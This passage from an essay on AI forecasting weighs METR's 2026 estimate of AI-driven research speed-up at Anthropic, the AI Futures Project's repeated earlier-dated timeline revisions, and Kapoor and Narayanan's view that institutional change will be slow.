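Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI. If the 80 percent applies to the growth factor, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That put Anthropic five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI alone of 1.2 to 2.4.

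Outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. As in 1983, the evidence came from an organization with money at stake, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. That does not prove bias, because METR reached its own conclusions.

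The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often and explains why. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They preferred to estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtract one, and extrapolate the result. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would be three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in eighteen months.

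All three updates of 2026 moved the dates earlier. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so a long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest that each had been too small, but three are too few to tell.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organizations, which change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor make the case at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. The 1980s programs offer some support, since the navy wanted and used its fleet readiness program, while the land vehicle never had a customer.

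The two groups are partly forecasting different things, since an AI system could outperform every human researcher in 2027 while hospitals and courts went on much as before. The groups also disagree about whether a system that capable would itself remove the obstacles to change in those institutions, and about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that this progress carries over to research, but METR's results on judgment tasks are evidence that much of the needed ability is still missing.

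They also differ in how easily anyone could prove them wrong. Lifland and colleagues named an event and a year and attached probabilities, which is more than DARPA's planners did. Observers should have a good idea by January 2028 whether the event happened, although its definition depends on what a company would prefer, which the company might not admit. Kapoor and colleagues gave no date for slow change, so a critic would have to decide how fast change must be to refute their view.
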